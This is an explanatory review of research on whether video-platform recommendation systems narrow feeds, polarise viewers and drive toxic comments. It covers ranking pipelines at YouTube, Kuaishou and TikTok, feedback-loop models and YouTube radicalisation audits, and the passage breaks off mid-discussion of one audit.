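# Toxic speech on video platforms: do recommendations, filter bubbles and polarisation cause it?

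## The argument that recommendations lead to toxic speech

Toxic speech is rude, disrespectful or hateful text that is likely to drive other people out of a discussion. On video platforms it appears mostly in the comments beneath a video. On some sites it also appears in danmaku (often called barrage or bullet comments in English-language papers), which are short viewer messages that fly across the picture at the moment they refer to. The same platforms run recommendation systems, software that selects and orders the videos offered to each viewer. Most of these systems personalise the selection based on what the viewer has watched, liked or skipped. Much research starts from the idea that these recommendations help to cause toxic speech. The idea is plausible, but it depends on several intermediate steps, some of which researchers have tested far better than others.

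Most of the research covers a few platforms. YouTube, which Google has owned since 2006, carries videos of every length. ByteDance, a Beijing company, launched Douyin in China in 2016 and its international counterpart, TikTok, a year later. Both apps open on a stream of short videos that start playing before the viewer chooses anything. Kuaishou is Douyin's main rival in China. Bilibili, also Chinese, began in 2009 as a site for fans of animation and games and is now a general video platform. It has both danmaku and an ordinary comment section, which makes it useful for studying comments.

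### Four links and a return path

The argument has four steps. First, the platform ranks videos by the viewer's past behaviour, so someone who watches two videos mocking a politician to the end gets more of them. Second, as such videos fill the feed, videos that defend the politician or cover other subjects drop out of it. Third, after weeks of hearing one side, the viewer takes a harder line on the politician's policies or comes to dislike the people who vote for him. Fourth, people whose opinions or feelings have polarised in this way write more toxic comments.

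The early part of this argument is standard in the literature. *Mechanisms and Attributes of Echo Chambers in Social Media* (2021) describes a self-reinforcing spiral in which recommendation algorithms supply more of the same, and users accept it and look for more of it because of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, favour and remember whatever fits existing opinions. *A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2021) adds homophily, people's habit of connecting with others like themselves, to the spiral. Both accounts end with a closed circle of belief, so the argument needs another step to get from there to hostile language.

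Toxic comments can also lead to more recommendations. A toxic comment provokes replies, which count as engagement, the measured reactions (watching, liking, sharing, commenting) that ranking systems learn from. A system that rewards engagement then shows the video to more people, some of whom join the argument. This could happen without polarisation or any narrowing of what people see, even on a platform that showed everybody the same feed. A researcher who finds more toxic comments under heavily recommended videos therefore cannot tell from that correlation alone whether the recommendations caused the toxicity or the reverse.

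The argument has two difficulties, even before looking at any data. First, the effect can shrink with each link in the chain. If, to use invented numbers, one unit of narrowing in a viewer's feed raises polarisation by 0.3 units, and one unit of polarisation raises toxic commenting by 0.3 units, then one unit of narrowing raises toxic commenting by only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 units by this route. Each link could be real and the total effect still too small to notice. Second, a viewer whose feed contains no opponents has fewer opponents to insult. The argument therefore works only if viewers abuse absent opponents in front of a friendly audience, or if feeds are less closed than assumed.

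### What the terms mean

Much of the confusion in this area comes from a few similar-sounding terms. The oldest of these ideas is selective exposure, which means that people tend to choose content they agree with, and it involves no software. For example, someone might search YouTube for critics of a vaccine and scroll past videos by doctors.

A filter bubble is a narrowed range of content that personalisation produces. The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term around 2010 and popularised it in his book *The Filter Bubble* (2011). In his best-known example, he asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" and compared two of their first pages of results. One had prominent links to the revolution then under way in the country, and the other had none. Pariser attributed the difference to the data Google held about his friends.

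An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear views they already share, whatever the cause. The regular commenters on a partisan commentator's videos may form one even if they all heard about the channel from a friend and searched for it by name, rather than finding it through the platform's recommendations.

"Information cocoon" is the usual term in Chinese research, but its meaning has changed. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced it in *Infotopia* (2006) to describe people who hear only what they choose to hear and find comforting. *Research on the formation mechanism of information cocoon and individual differences* compares them to a silkworm that shuts itself in, which means that people create their own cocoons. Later writers gave algorithms a larger role. *The psychological motivation of users actively constructing information cocoons* describes this shift as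 leaning towards technological determinism, although it also includes "algorithmic mechanisms" in Sunstein's original definition. *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations* (2025) still associates Sunstein with self-selection and Pariser with personalisation, while *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) includes both causes in its definition. The broad sense is now more practical. It covers any narrow range of topics or views that a person settles into through choice, personalisation or both, as when a Douyin user sees almost nothing except fishing and basketball.

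A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that grows more extreme, for example from a lecture on immigration policy to an angry monologue to a channel that calls for expulsions. The use of this term varies too. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) quotes a definition under which recommendations lead viewers of radical content to watch more of it than they otherwise would. This definition doesn't require the videos to become more extreme, and it applies to people who were already watching radical videos. Applying it also requires a comparison with what they would have watched without the recommendations, which nobody can observe directly. The paper acknowledges that such definitions are hard to turn into measurements when auditing a platform.

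Finally, there are two kinds of polarisation. Issue polarisation is the movement of opinions towards the extremes, as when people who wanted slightly less immigration come to want none, and people who wanted slightly more come to want no limits. Affective polarisation is people's dislike of the opposing political group, whatever their views on issues. For example, two neighbours who favour the same tax rate may still dislike each other because they vote for different parties.

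### The argument in a study of Bilibili

Wang, Liu and Yoshida (2025) set out the argument in the introduction to *Understanding Toxic Interaction Across User and Video Clusters in Social Video Platforms*. Recommendation systems rank content by clicks, viewing time and likes, and such systems "may foster information cocoons or filter bubbles". Long exposure to uniform content "has been linked to the polarization of opinions", and people in polarised groups are more prone to intense emotion and toxic speech.

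Wang and colleagues support their claim about ranking with a 2010 description of YouTube's recommendation system, which is reasonable evidence only for how YouTube worked then. They cite a 2025 systematic review of echo chamber research for narrowing and a study of information cocoons for polarisation. They cite nothing for the step from polarised groups to toxic speech, even though that step matters most to a paper about toxic interaction.

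Their own study does not fill the gap either. They analyse comments and danmaku about one controversial reality show at a single point in time, and they say that the work does not capture causal processes. Only in their discussion do they suggest that emotional topics spread faster and that recommendation feedback may shape bursts of toxicity. This is acceptable in a descriptive paper. Introductions in this field often present background the way this one does, so it is worth checking what the references contain.

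*Information cocoons in online navigation* (Hou, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the work cited for polarisation, studies networks of recommended links. On the website of the journal *Science*, each article's page lists a few other recommended articles. Hou and colleagues treated every article as a point and every recommendation as an arrow, and did the same for the journal *PNAS* and for Kindle books on Amazon. They defined an "information cocoon" as a set of items in which a reader can get from any item to any other by following arrows, and from which no arrow leads out. A reader who enters such a set and only clicks recommendations never leaves it.

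To measure the damage, they simulated a reader who clicks recommended links at random, making as many clicks as the network has items. If the arrows point to random places, the sum is simple. With N items, of which the reader has already seen n, the next click reaches a new one with probability 1 − n/N. After t clicks the reader has therefore seen about N(1 − e^(−t/N)) items, and after N clicks about 63% of everything. In the real networks the simulated reader saw far less:

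| Network | Items | Items inside cocoons | Share of visits going to cocoons | Share of all items seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* articles | 7,730 | 350 | 94.77% | 0.44% |
| *PNAS* articles | 59,479 | 415 | 96.98% | 0.67% |
| Amazon Kindle books | 119,636 | 10,859 | 95.81% | 0.07% |

Hou and colleagues tested whether popular items caused the cocoons, since some articles and books attract far more arrows than others. They shuffled the arrows while keeping the number that pointed at each item. The cocoons disappeared and the reader again covered about as much as in a random network, so popularity alone did not explain them. The likely cause is similarity. If A is among the items most similar to B, then B is probably among those most similar to A, so a system that recommends only the closest matches keeps leading readers back to the same few items.

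This is good evidence that one kind of recommendation can narrow what a person reaches. But the simulated reader is unrealistic, because it clicks through 119,636 Kindle recommendations without ever using the search box. The high share of visits to cocoons also depends on a walk long enough to enter one and stay there. In these networks, each item links to the same recommendations for everyone, whereas a TikTok feed changes with each viewer. The paper itself describes its cocoons as an extreme form of filter bubble in one particular setting.

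Only one part of the study involved a video platform. For a week in November 2020, the team changed one of the methods that the Chinese video site iQiyi used to propose videos for its landing page. For a random 5% of users, the method returned five videos drawn at random from the ten most relevant, while everyone else got the top five. Users in the test group played 73.22% of the recommended videos they clicked, against 73.12% for the rest, and average playing time hardly differed, so loosening the match slightly at least did not put viewers off.

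The study does not measure opinion. Its opening paragraph mentions polarisation as something the spread of cocoons "may result in", citing other people's work. According to its limitations section, the study examined only access to more items and left the sameness of the content for future research, apart from a small check that found recommended *Science* articles share more title words than random pairs do. Wang and colleagues in effect cite the study for the wrong link in the argument. It supports narrowing, in a special sense, but provides no evidence on whether narrow exposure polarises anybody.

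The review that the Bilibili paper cites for narrowing is a stranger choice, because it covers 129 studies of echo chambers and filter bubbles to explain why researchers disagree about whether these exist and what they do. It mainly finds that the answer depends on the definition and method used. Studies that look at homophily, or apply computational methods to platform data, often support the echo chamber hypothesis, while studies of the content people are exposed to, and surveys of their wider media use, tend to challenge it. The review also identifies regional, political, cultural and platform-specific biases in what researchers have chosen to study. These findings are consistent with a cautious "may foster", but the Bilibili paper introduces the claim with "Empirical studies show" and leaves out the evidence against it.

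### Why the same evidence can seem to agree or clash

The review found a split because network studies and surveys measure different things. Network studies map who follows whom and find echo chambers, while surveys cover what people read, watch and hear, and find varied sources. Both are right about what they measured, because people in a tight cluster of followers can still get plenty from outside it.

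*Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also criticises the computational literature for mixed definitions and incompatible measures, which make findings difficult to compare. For example, "filter bubble" can mean that personalisation makes different people's feeds less alike, or that it makes each person's own feed less varied. The paper describes simulation work in which conventional recommendation algorithms mostly affected the differences between users and had little effect on the variety within one user's feed. Whether that counts as a filter bubble depends on which meaning a researcher uses.

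Confusing topics with viewpoints causes similar trouble. A Tsinghua University feature on its researchers' work on cocoons describes users whose access shrinks to a few topics as they interact with the algorithm. The Douyin user with the fishing and basketball videos fits that description, but the example involves no political opinion. This narrowing is compatible with a study that finds a healthy mix of left and right in people's news, because one concerns topics and the other concerns viewpoints.

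Studies can appear to agree when they have measured different things, and this is hard to spot. Suppose one team finds that nearly all the commenters under a channel share a view, and another finds that personalised feeds are narrower than unpersonalised ones. Both may report that echo chambers exist. But only the second finding is evidence about the effect of recommendations, because the commenters may have chosen the channel themselves and would then stay there if personalisation were switched off.

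The conclusion can depend on whether a claim is about echo chambers, filter bubbles or polarisation. In *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence on each separately. They concluded that echo chambers are much less widespread than people commonly assume, found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis, and judged the evidence on polarisation to be mixed. Evidence for one of the three therefore cannot be used as evidence for another. Their review covers digital platforms and news use in general, so it does not settle the matter for video feeds.

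Confusion over the meaning of "polarisation" affects the central argument. Researchers often use the word for a whole population splitting into camps, which can happen because individuals change their minds or because moderate people stop posting. An experiment on viewers tests only whether individuals change. If it finds no change in opinions on an issue such as the minimum wage, it has tested issue polarisation but not affective polarisation. Affective polarisation seems the more likely cause of toxic speech, since an insult expresses contempt for a person or group more readily than it expresses a position on wages.

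## How a video feed ranks, learns and could narrow

Engineers at YouTube and Kuaishou have described in some detail how their systems rank videos. Outsiders have a harder time seeing how that ranking could narrow a viewer's feed, and much of what researchers know about this comes from mathematical models.

### From millions of videos to six

When a viewer opens the app or swipes to the next video, the app requests a recommendation from the platform's servers. Kuaishou's servers receive more than 400,000 requests a second and have less than half a second to answer each, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), its engineers' description of their newer recommendation system. That is too little time to assess millions of videos in detail, so the system discards most of them with a quick, rough method and evaluates only the rest carefully.

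*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) lists four stages that large video platforms typically use. Candidate generation picks a short list of videos from the whole catalogue. A prediction model then estimates how the viewer would react to each one, such as whether they would click and how long they would watch. Ranking combines these estimates into one score per video and sorts the videos by score. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order to account for factors that are missed when each video is scored separately. For example, five clips of the same goal might each score highly but be too repetitive to show together.

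*GoalRank* (2025) describes a short-video platform with over half a billion daily users and tens of millions of videos, where the first stage passes on 120 candidates and the viewer gets six. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes another platform, with over 100 million daily users, where the last stage rescores 50 videos and shows the top six. Picking 120 videos from a catalogue of 30 million would leave one in 250,000 before the careful ranking begins. A feed can therefore narrow at the first stage, and a re-ranker that favours variety can only choose from the videos it receives.

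Candidate videos usually come from several sources. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) simulates a platform whose "TikTok-style" setting mixes videos that match the viewer's interests with trending videos, recent uploads and videos from accounts the viewer follows. A new upload has no record of reactions, so the simulation first shows it about 100 times. If enough people keep watching, it gets about 500 more showings, and after that it can spread widely. The simulation imitates common practice, so it is weaker evidence about TikTok than a disclosure by the company would be.

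Once the videos are on the screen, the app logs how long the viewer watches each one and whether she likes, shares or comments on it. These logs become training data for the next version of the model. Wu and colleagues describe how YouTube's ranking function trains continuously on the past few days of logs.

### How comments can decide the order

The simplest way to combine the predictions is a weighted sum:

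score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is a prediction, such as the probability that the viewer will like the video, and each w is the weight the platform gives to that reaction. Wu and colleagues give this as an example of the hand-designed formulas used by most companies, including Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou. Engineers tune the weights by experiment.

Suppose that a cooking lesson and an attack on a politician compete for the same place in a feed. The numbers here are invented:

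| Reaction | Weight | Cooking lesson | Attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Likes | 2 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Shares | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Comments | 5 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| **Score** | | **0.93** | **1.10** |

The lesson scores 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.93, and the attack scores 0.50 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.40 = 1.10. The viewer is more likely to finish and like the lesson, but the attack ranks higher because it draws more comments. Without the comment term, the lesson would lead by 0.88 to 0.70. The attack scores higher once the weight on comments exceeds about 2.6.

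The content of the comments does not affect this sum. The *OneRec Technical Report* defines Kuaishou's comment prediction as the probability that a viewer will comment, so a thank-you counts as much as an insult. A platform can therefore promote videos that start arguments even if nobody chose to reward hostility. How often this happens depends on the weights, which platforms rarely publish, and on how many of the extra comments are hostile.

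Platforms also can't raise every reaction at once. When engineers tested the re-ranker in *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* on live users, like and comment rates rose slightly, while watch time and sharing fell slightly. A platform that wanted more comments might have to accept less watch time.

### What the platforms have published

Wang and colleagues' Bilibili paper cites a 2010 description of YouTube, when its recommendation system was much simpler. YouTube counted how often people watched two videos in the same session and used the counts to find videos related to those a viewer had already watched or liked. It already used comments, ratings and shares as signs of a video's quality when ranking. It also limited how many recommendations could come from a single channel, which was a crude safeguard against repetition.

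By 2016 YouTube was using neural networks to recommend videos. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes one network that generates candidates and another that ranks them. According to a blog summary with the same title (2016), the ranking network predicted expected watch time. In training, a click counted for more the longer the person watched, so clicks on a misleading thumbnail counted for little if people stopped watching after five seconds.

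By 2019 YouTube no longer ranked by expected watch time alone. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a system with several competing objectives, which considers behaviours including clicking, rating and commenting. The paper argues that none of these alone reflects what a video is worth to the viewer, so the system combines its estimates into a final score. The paper also identifies selection bias as a problem. People can only react to videos the system has shown them, so the logs partly record its earlier choices.

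The weighted sum is no longer a literal description of YouTube. Wu and colleagues replaced a hand-designed formula there with one that orders videos by

[p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave))] × lift

where p(leave) is the probability that the viewer gives up on the list when she reaches this video. The lift is the extra satisfaction that YouTube expects over the longer term if she clicks instead of leaving. Take a video with a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance that the viewer leaves and a lift of 3. It scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A more clickable video with a 20% chance of a click, a 5% chance of leaving and a lift of 1 scores only 0.8. The predictions of short-term behaviour still go in as inputs, and weights still balance the secondary goals. The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% over the old formula, and adding the chance of leaving raised it by another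 0.66%.

In 2025 YouTube changed how it finds candidate videos to recommend. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) adapted Gemini, Google's language model, to generate recommendations much as it generates text. Every video gets a short code, a little like a library shelf mark, with the broad category first and finer distinctions after it. The model takes the codes of roughly the last 100 videos a viewer watched and generates the code of a video they might watch next. YouTube uses the system for long videos and Shorts.

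PLUM shows a wider range of videos than the system it was tested against. To measure this, He and colleagues counted how many different videos made up 95% of what each system showed. PLUM's figure was 2.6 times as high for long videos and 13.2 times as high for Shorts. But the count pools all viewers, so it could be high even if each person's feed covered only their own hobby. The paper also reports that PLUM's method for generating codes performed better than random sampling but reduced diversity somewhat.

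Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens are All You Need*, extended similar codes to YouTube's ranking models. On the home page, the codes completely replaced what the model had learned about each individual video. Overall results stayed level, and click-through rates on the team's measures of fresh content rose by 0.59% to 1.11%. A new jazz video shares the first part of its code with other jazz videos, so the system can offer it to jazz fans before anyone has watched it.

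The best-known account of TikTok's ranking score is an internal document that *The New York Times* described in 2021. Its simplified formula was a weighted sum of the predicted chances of a like, a comment and a play, plus the expected playing time. The document is now five years old, so the current formula may well differ.

Kuaishou has made the most radical change. Its engineers used to combine predicted clicks, likes, comments and watch time using hand-set weights, which they found inaccurate and poorly tailored to individual viewers. The *OneRec Technical Report* describes a single generative model that replaces the separate stages, and a second network that learns to score each video for each viewer. The inputs include the viewer's 20 most recent interactions, 256 earlier ones that she engaged with strongly, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. They also record whether she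 liked, disliked, forwarded or commented on each video.

Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of its traffic. The generative model alone reduced comments by 1.56% on the main app compared with the existing system. When the engineers added a step that picked the generated videos with the highest learned scores, comments rose by 5.27% instead. Views rose by 2.52% in the same group, so part of the gain came from people seeing more videos. If both figures are totals, comments per view still rose by about 2.7%. A later Kuaishou model, described in *UniFormer* (2026), raised comments by 1.49% on the main app and 1.82% on its Lite version, roughly double the increase in watch time.

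These experiments show that the ranking caused the extra comments, because Kuaishou assigned the systems to different slices of traffic. There is also a real mechanism by which comments affect recommendations. But the figures count comments regardless of tone, and they compare one personalised system with another.

Kuaishou also used the score to limit some content. Its engineers noticed that OneRec tended to show more recycled clips from "viral content farms", so they lowered the score of these clips whenever they exceeded a set share of recommendations. This reduced the clips' exposure by 9.59% while watch time held steady. A platform can therefore sometimes show less of what its model would otherwise recommend without losing watch time.

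### A feedback loop with two topics

Ranking is circular because the system learns from logged reactions to videos that it chose. A small model shows how this could narrow a feed. Suppose a viewer watches 60% of the videos she gets on topic A and 40% of those on topic B. Before each round, the system sets the mix of topics to match the mix she watched in the previous round.

The first feed has 50 videos on each topic. She watches 30 on A and 20 on B, so A makes up 60% of the next feed. Of those 60 A videos she watches 36, and of the 40 B videos she watches 16, which raises A's share to 36/52, or 69%. In general, if A's share is now p, its next share is

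0.6p / (0.6p + 0.4(1 − p))

The ratio of A to B grows by half every round. After ten rounds it is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and A fills more than 98% of the feed. The viewer's taste has not changed, and she would still watch four in ten of any B videos the feed offered.

Now suppose the system always splits a fifth of the feed evenly between the topics and matches the rest to her viewing. A's next share becomes 0.1 plus 0.8 times the expression above, and A's share settles near 76%.

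Researchers often measure the variety of a feed by its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. An even mix of two topics has an entropy of 1 bit, and a feed with a single topic has 0.

| Round | A's share, copying only | Entropy (bits) | A's share, a fifth split evenly | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.97 | 58% | 0.98 |
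| 2 | 69% | 0.89 | 64% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.78 | 68% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.12 | 76% | 0.80 |
| Long run | 100% | 0 | 76% | 0.79 |

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common topics that would have the same variety. This number is 2 for the even mix, about 1.09 for the copied feed after ten rounds, and about 1.73 for the feed with the reserved fifth.

Entropy depends on how researchers sort the videos. If they put all political videos in one category, a feed of only political videos scores 0, whether they come from one party or from all of them.

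In this model the narrowing comes from the copying rule. A system that divided the number of videos watched by the number shown would learn her true rates, 60% for A and 40% for B. If it then split the feed in proportion to those rates, A would stay at 60% indefinitely. If it always showed the topic with the higher rate, A would fill the feed as soon as the system had learned the rates. Depending on the rule, the same viewer could end up with anything from a mild tilt to a single topic. Real ranking resembles the last rule in that it sorts by score and keeps the top few, but it scores individual videos, so a very good B video can beat a dull A video.

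Boredom can also stop the feed from narrowing further. Suppose she watches 60% of A videos when they fill half the feed, and this rate falls by six percentage points for every ten points A gains in the feed. When A reaches 83% of the feed, she watches A no more often than B, so the copying system stops narrowing the feed, leaving its entropy at 0.65. A change in her tastes can reverse the loop. If she comes to prefer B by the same margin after ten rounds, the feed returns to an even split after ten more.

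### What published models assume

Piao and colleagues (2023), in *Human–AI adaptive dynamics drives the emergence of information cocoons*, built a model of this kind and compared it with real behaviour. Their two datasets, one from video content and the other from Microsoft News, held more than 500 million records in total. Tsinghua University describes how the model moves between a diverse state, a partial cocoon and a deep cocoon. Two mechanisms push it towards a cocoon: matching by similarity, which offers people more of what they have seen, and learning from positive feedback, which strengthens the match each time somebody accepts a recommendation. Negative feedback, such as a thumbs-down, and random exploration push it towards diversity.

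The model predicts critical transitions between the three states, where a small change can tip a person from one state into another. The two-topic loop has no such tipping points, and A's final share moves smoothly towards half as the reserved share of the feed grows. Tipping points matter for attempts to widen feeds, because a little extra variety could have almost no effect on someone well inside a cocoon but a large effect on someone near its edge.

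In the two-topic loop, only the feed changes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the viewer's interests change too. In one of their models, each showing of an item changes the viewer's interest in it as follows:

new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b

With b = 0 and k = 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to about 2.6 after ten showings, and a dislike of −1 deepens to about −2.6. With k = −0.1, the same interest fades to about 0.35. Jiang and colleagues call the process degenerate if interest moves arbitrarily far from where it started. Whether that happens here depends mainly on k, which is a property of the viewer. The recommendation system can only speed up or slow down the process.

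They then simulated a viewer who sees five items at a time and is more likely to click on an item the more it interests her. Each item has its own small, fixed step. A click changes her interest in the item by that step, and a skip changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. For some items the step is negative, so a click makes her less interested, a simple form of boredom. They ran this viewer through five recommendation systems for 5,000 rounds and averaged the results over 30 runs.

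Four of the five systems quickly narrowed both the feed and the viewer's strongest interests to the five items whose steps were most positive. The fastest knew the steps in advance and always served the items with the largest ones. Next came a system that knew her current interests perfectly, followed by two standard learning methods that balance trying new items against repeating successful ones. The fifth system chose items at random, and her interests still drifted to extremes, although much more slowly. A more accurate system is worse by this measure because it shows her fewer items she doesn't want.

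Jiang and colleagues found that some random exploration can speed up degeneration, because it helps the system identify the items that reinforce themselves most strongly. In the two-topic loop, by contrast, the reserved fifth is permanent, and the system never uses it to find more addictive items. The benefit of exploration therefore depends on whether it guarantees a place for variety or just gathers information for later targeting. YouTube's ranking function does some of the latter. According to Wu and colleagues, it occasionally moves a random candidate to the top of the list and uses the reactions to check its predictions. That candidate has already passed through candidate generation, so it may not be far from the viewer's usual interests.

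Jiang and colleagues propose continually expanding the catalogue and limiting how often any one item can appear. Runaway interest requires endless repetition, which is unavoidable if the catalogue grows too slowly. People upload new videos all the time, but the "items" in the model can also be whole categories, and a platform gains new topics far more slowly than new videos. A feed may therefore stay on one topic without ever repeating a video. The codes that Li and colleagues describe make this problem worse, since they let a system recognise at once that a new video is similar to earlier ones.

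*An Exploratory Study on Information Cocoon in Recommender Systems* instead ran ordinary algorithms on real users' data from two fields. It found cocoons across the algorithms it tested, though to different degrees. Re-ranking for diversity helped only to a limited extent, which varied with the underlying algorithm. This fits the funnel described above, in which a re-ranker can only rearrange the candidates it gets. The study's own method also checks how similar each candidate is to what the user consumed in the past, because a varied list can still repeat earlier topics.

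These models all concern topics or interests. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) adds opinions, in a model where people move towards views close enough to their own and ignore the rest. When the simulated platform recommended by content, people first separated into groups and their opinions diverged only afterwards. Polarisation came later than it otherwise would have but ended up stronger. The simulated network did not follow this sequence when the platform recommended by social links. If real platforms worked like the content-based simulation, researchers who stopped after a few weeks could find separated audiences with unchanged opinions and wrongly conclude that the separation was harmless. However, the model assumes that people ignore distant views, which may not be true of real people.

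### From simulated feeds to real ones

A simulation can prove that certain assumptions are enough to narrow a feed. It can also overturn intuitions, as it did when exploration made things worse. Researchers can also put the same simulated viewer through five different systems, which they can't do with a real person.

A model can't show that its own assumptions hold. Interest keeps growing when k = 0.1 and fades when k = −0.1, and a real viewer may be closer to the first for political commentary and to the second for cat videos. The time scale is also uncertain, because ten rounds of the two-topic loop could correspond to an hour of swiping or to several months, depending on how quickly a platform reacts. Most of the models also leave out search, links from friends and the option of closing the app, all of which let real viewers escape a narrow feed.

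Even real viewing records may not show why a feed narrowed. If a viewer's feed turns from a mixture into almost nothing but basketball between March and June, the cause could be the feedback loop or the playoffs, and a model fitted to her records alone can't tell them apart. Logged data also favours familiar recommendations. *NEXT* (2026), a test of a new source of candidates on a short-video platform with about 100 million users, reports that standard offline measures reward a system for replaying past engagement and penalise sensible suggestions that are new. With live users, the new source raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos seen by 0.51%, so a slightly wider selection did not reduce viewing time on that platform.

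Live experiments can also test the feedback loop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes one on a large Chinese short-video platform, which ranks its feed by predicted viewing time, likes and shares. The researchers made a narrow, brief change to what randomly chosen users saw, so that they could separate its immediate effect on people from what the system learned from their reactions. If a feed still looks different after such a change ends, a likely reason is retraining, which simulations have to assume. Audits and viewing records are needed to show whether retraining narrows ordinary viewers' feeds, and by how much.

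## Whether video recommendations narrow what people see

Three different patterns in a feed can be taken as evidence of a filter bubble, and each can occur without the others. The feed may recommend more of what a viewer already watches, such as videos about vaccines. It may favour one side in politics, for example by showing conservatives more videos they agree with than it shows liberals. Or it may recommend increasingly extreme videos, leading a viewer from a senator's speech to a white nationalist's channel.

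Audits and viewing records suggest that feeds on YouTube and TikTok follow users' interests, although much less for some topics than for others. Evidence conflicts on whether the feeds favour one political side. Studies of how YouTube has worked since 2019 have found little movement towards the extremes.

### How researchers observe a feed

A sock-puppet audit uses automated accounts that imitate viewers. Researchers script everything each account does. They might train it by having it watch a hundred conservative videos, and then record what the platform offers it. If a conservative account and a liberal one follow otherwise identical scripts but get different feeds, the difference is probably due to how the platform responds to their histories. The scripts are unrealistic, however, because few people watch a hundred political videos in a row or accept every recommendation.

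Donated viewing histories record what real people watched. Users download them from the platform and give them to researchers. The French project *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (2026) analysed 964,000 public TikTok videos, with 16 billion views between them, about that autumn's school blockades and demonstrations. View counts don't show who watched which videos, so in November the team asked TikTok users for their watch histories. People who agree to such requests may not be typical, and researchers can't tell from a history what its owner would have watched if the platform had ranked videos differently.

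In browser tracking, a panel of people install software that logs the web pages they visit. The logs show whether someone reached a video from a search, a link on another site or a recommendation. Standard logs record only the pages people opened, not the recommendations they ignored, although some browser extensions record those too. Many panels also cover only desktop computers, which is a serious gap in studies of apps that people use on their phones.

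### YouTube from 2019 to 2022

Much of the early concern was about a supposed pipeline to the far right. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) looked for one in 330,925 videos from 349 channels. Besides mainstream media, they studied three political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose set of commentators who criticise progressive politics. The "alt-lite" opposes political correctness and feminism but distances itself from ethnic nationalism, while the "alt-right" is white nationalist. The team tracked individual commenters and found that many moved from milder channels to more extreme ones.

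Comments leave a long public record of which channels people visited, but they don't show what led people there. Someone who moved to an alt-right channel may have followed a recommendation, a friend's link or a guest who appeared on a milder show. The team therefore also collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019. Alt-lite videos were easy to reach from Intellectual Dark Web channels, but alt-right videos could be reached only through channel recommendations, not video recommendations. This test used no viewing history, so it doesn't show what YouTube recommended to people who already watched such channels.

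Two browser-tracking studies from 2021 found a larger role for people's own choices. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, by Hosseinmardi and others, used the browsing histories of more than 300,000 people. On average, viewing of radical videos did not rise over the months or within a session, and people who watched them also tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web. According to *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* by Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), Hosseinmardi's study found that 8.5% of views of extreme videos came from the homepage and 31.8% from recommendations attached to another video. The other 60% or so began some other way.

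Chen, Nyhan and colleagues tracked 915 people for *Exposure to Alternative & Extremist Content on YouTube*. Of these, 9.2% watched at least one video from an extremist channel, but fewer than 1% of the recommendations that people followed led to one. The people who watched such channels tended to subscribe to them, according to the summary in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which also notes that a recommendation may have introduced them to the channel in the first place. Even if YouTube's recommendations brought in few new viewers, people who watched extremist videos were recommended more of them.

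Other studies from those years seem more critical of recommendations. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, selected 23 of 1,187 candidate studies to examine whether YouTube's recommendations lead to problematic content such as extremism, conspiracy theories and videos unsafe for children. Fourteen implicated the recommendation system, seven had mixed results and two cleared it. But the review's definition of leading to problematic content includes recommending more of it to people who already watch it. That is evidence that recommendations follow people's interests, but not much evidence about whether they make anyone's viewing more extreme. Only four of the 23 studies took personalisation into account. The review also treated all the studies as equal in quality, so the count of fourteen to two is a poor guide to the recommendation system's actual effect.

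Some of the disagreement may come from changes to YouTube itself. In 2019 the company changed its recommendations and claimed this cut the watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%. One study in the review found that YouTube recommended conspiracy videos less often over time, although someone who started from a conspiracy video could still get more. The 2019 change would explain why newer studies tend to find less radicalisation than the early anecdotes suggested. Outsiders can't test this properly because they can't rebuild the old system and run it next to the new one.

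### Two experiments on YouTube's recommendations

Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 automated accounts by having each one watch 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five groups, ranging from very left to very right. The team placed each video on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right) by checking whether the people who tweeted about it followed liberal or conservative public figures. After this training, each account recorded its homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation up to 20 times in a row.

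The homepages clearly matched the training. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, the published version of the study, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) report that the top video was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left-wing for 58.0% of the very-left ones. But about 16% of very-left accounts had a right-leaning video at the top, and about 8% of very-right accounts had a left-leaning one.

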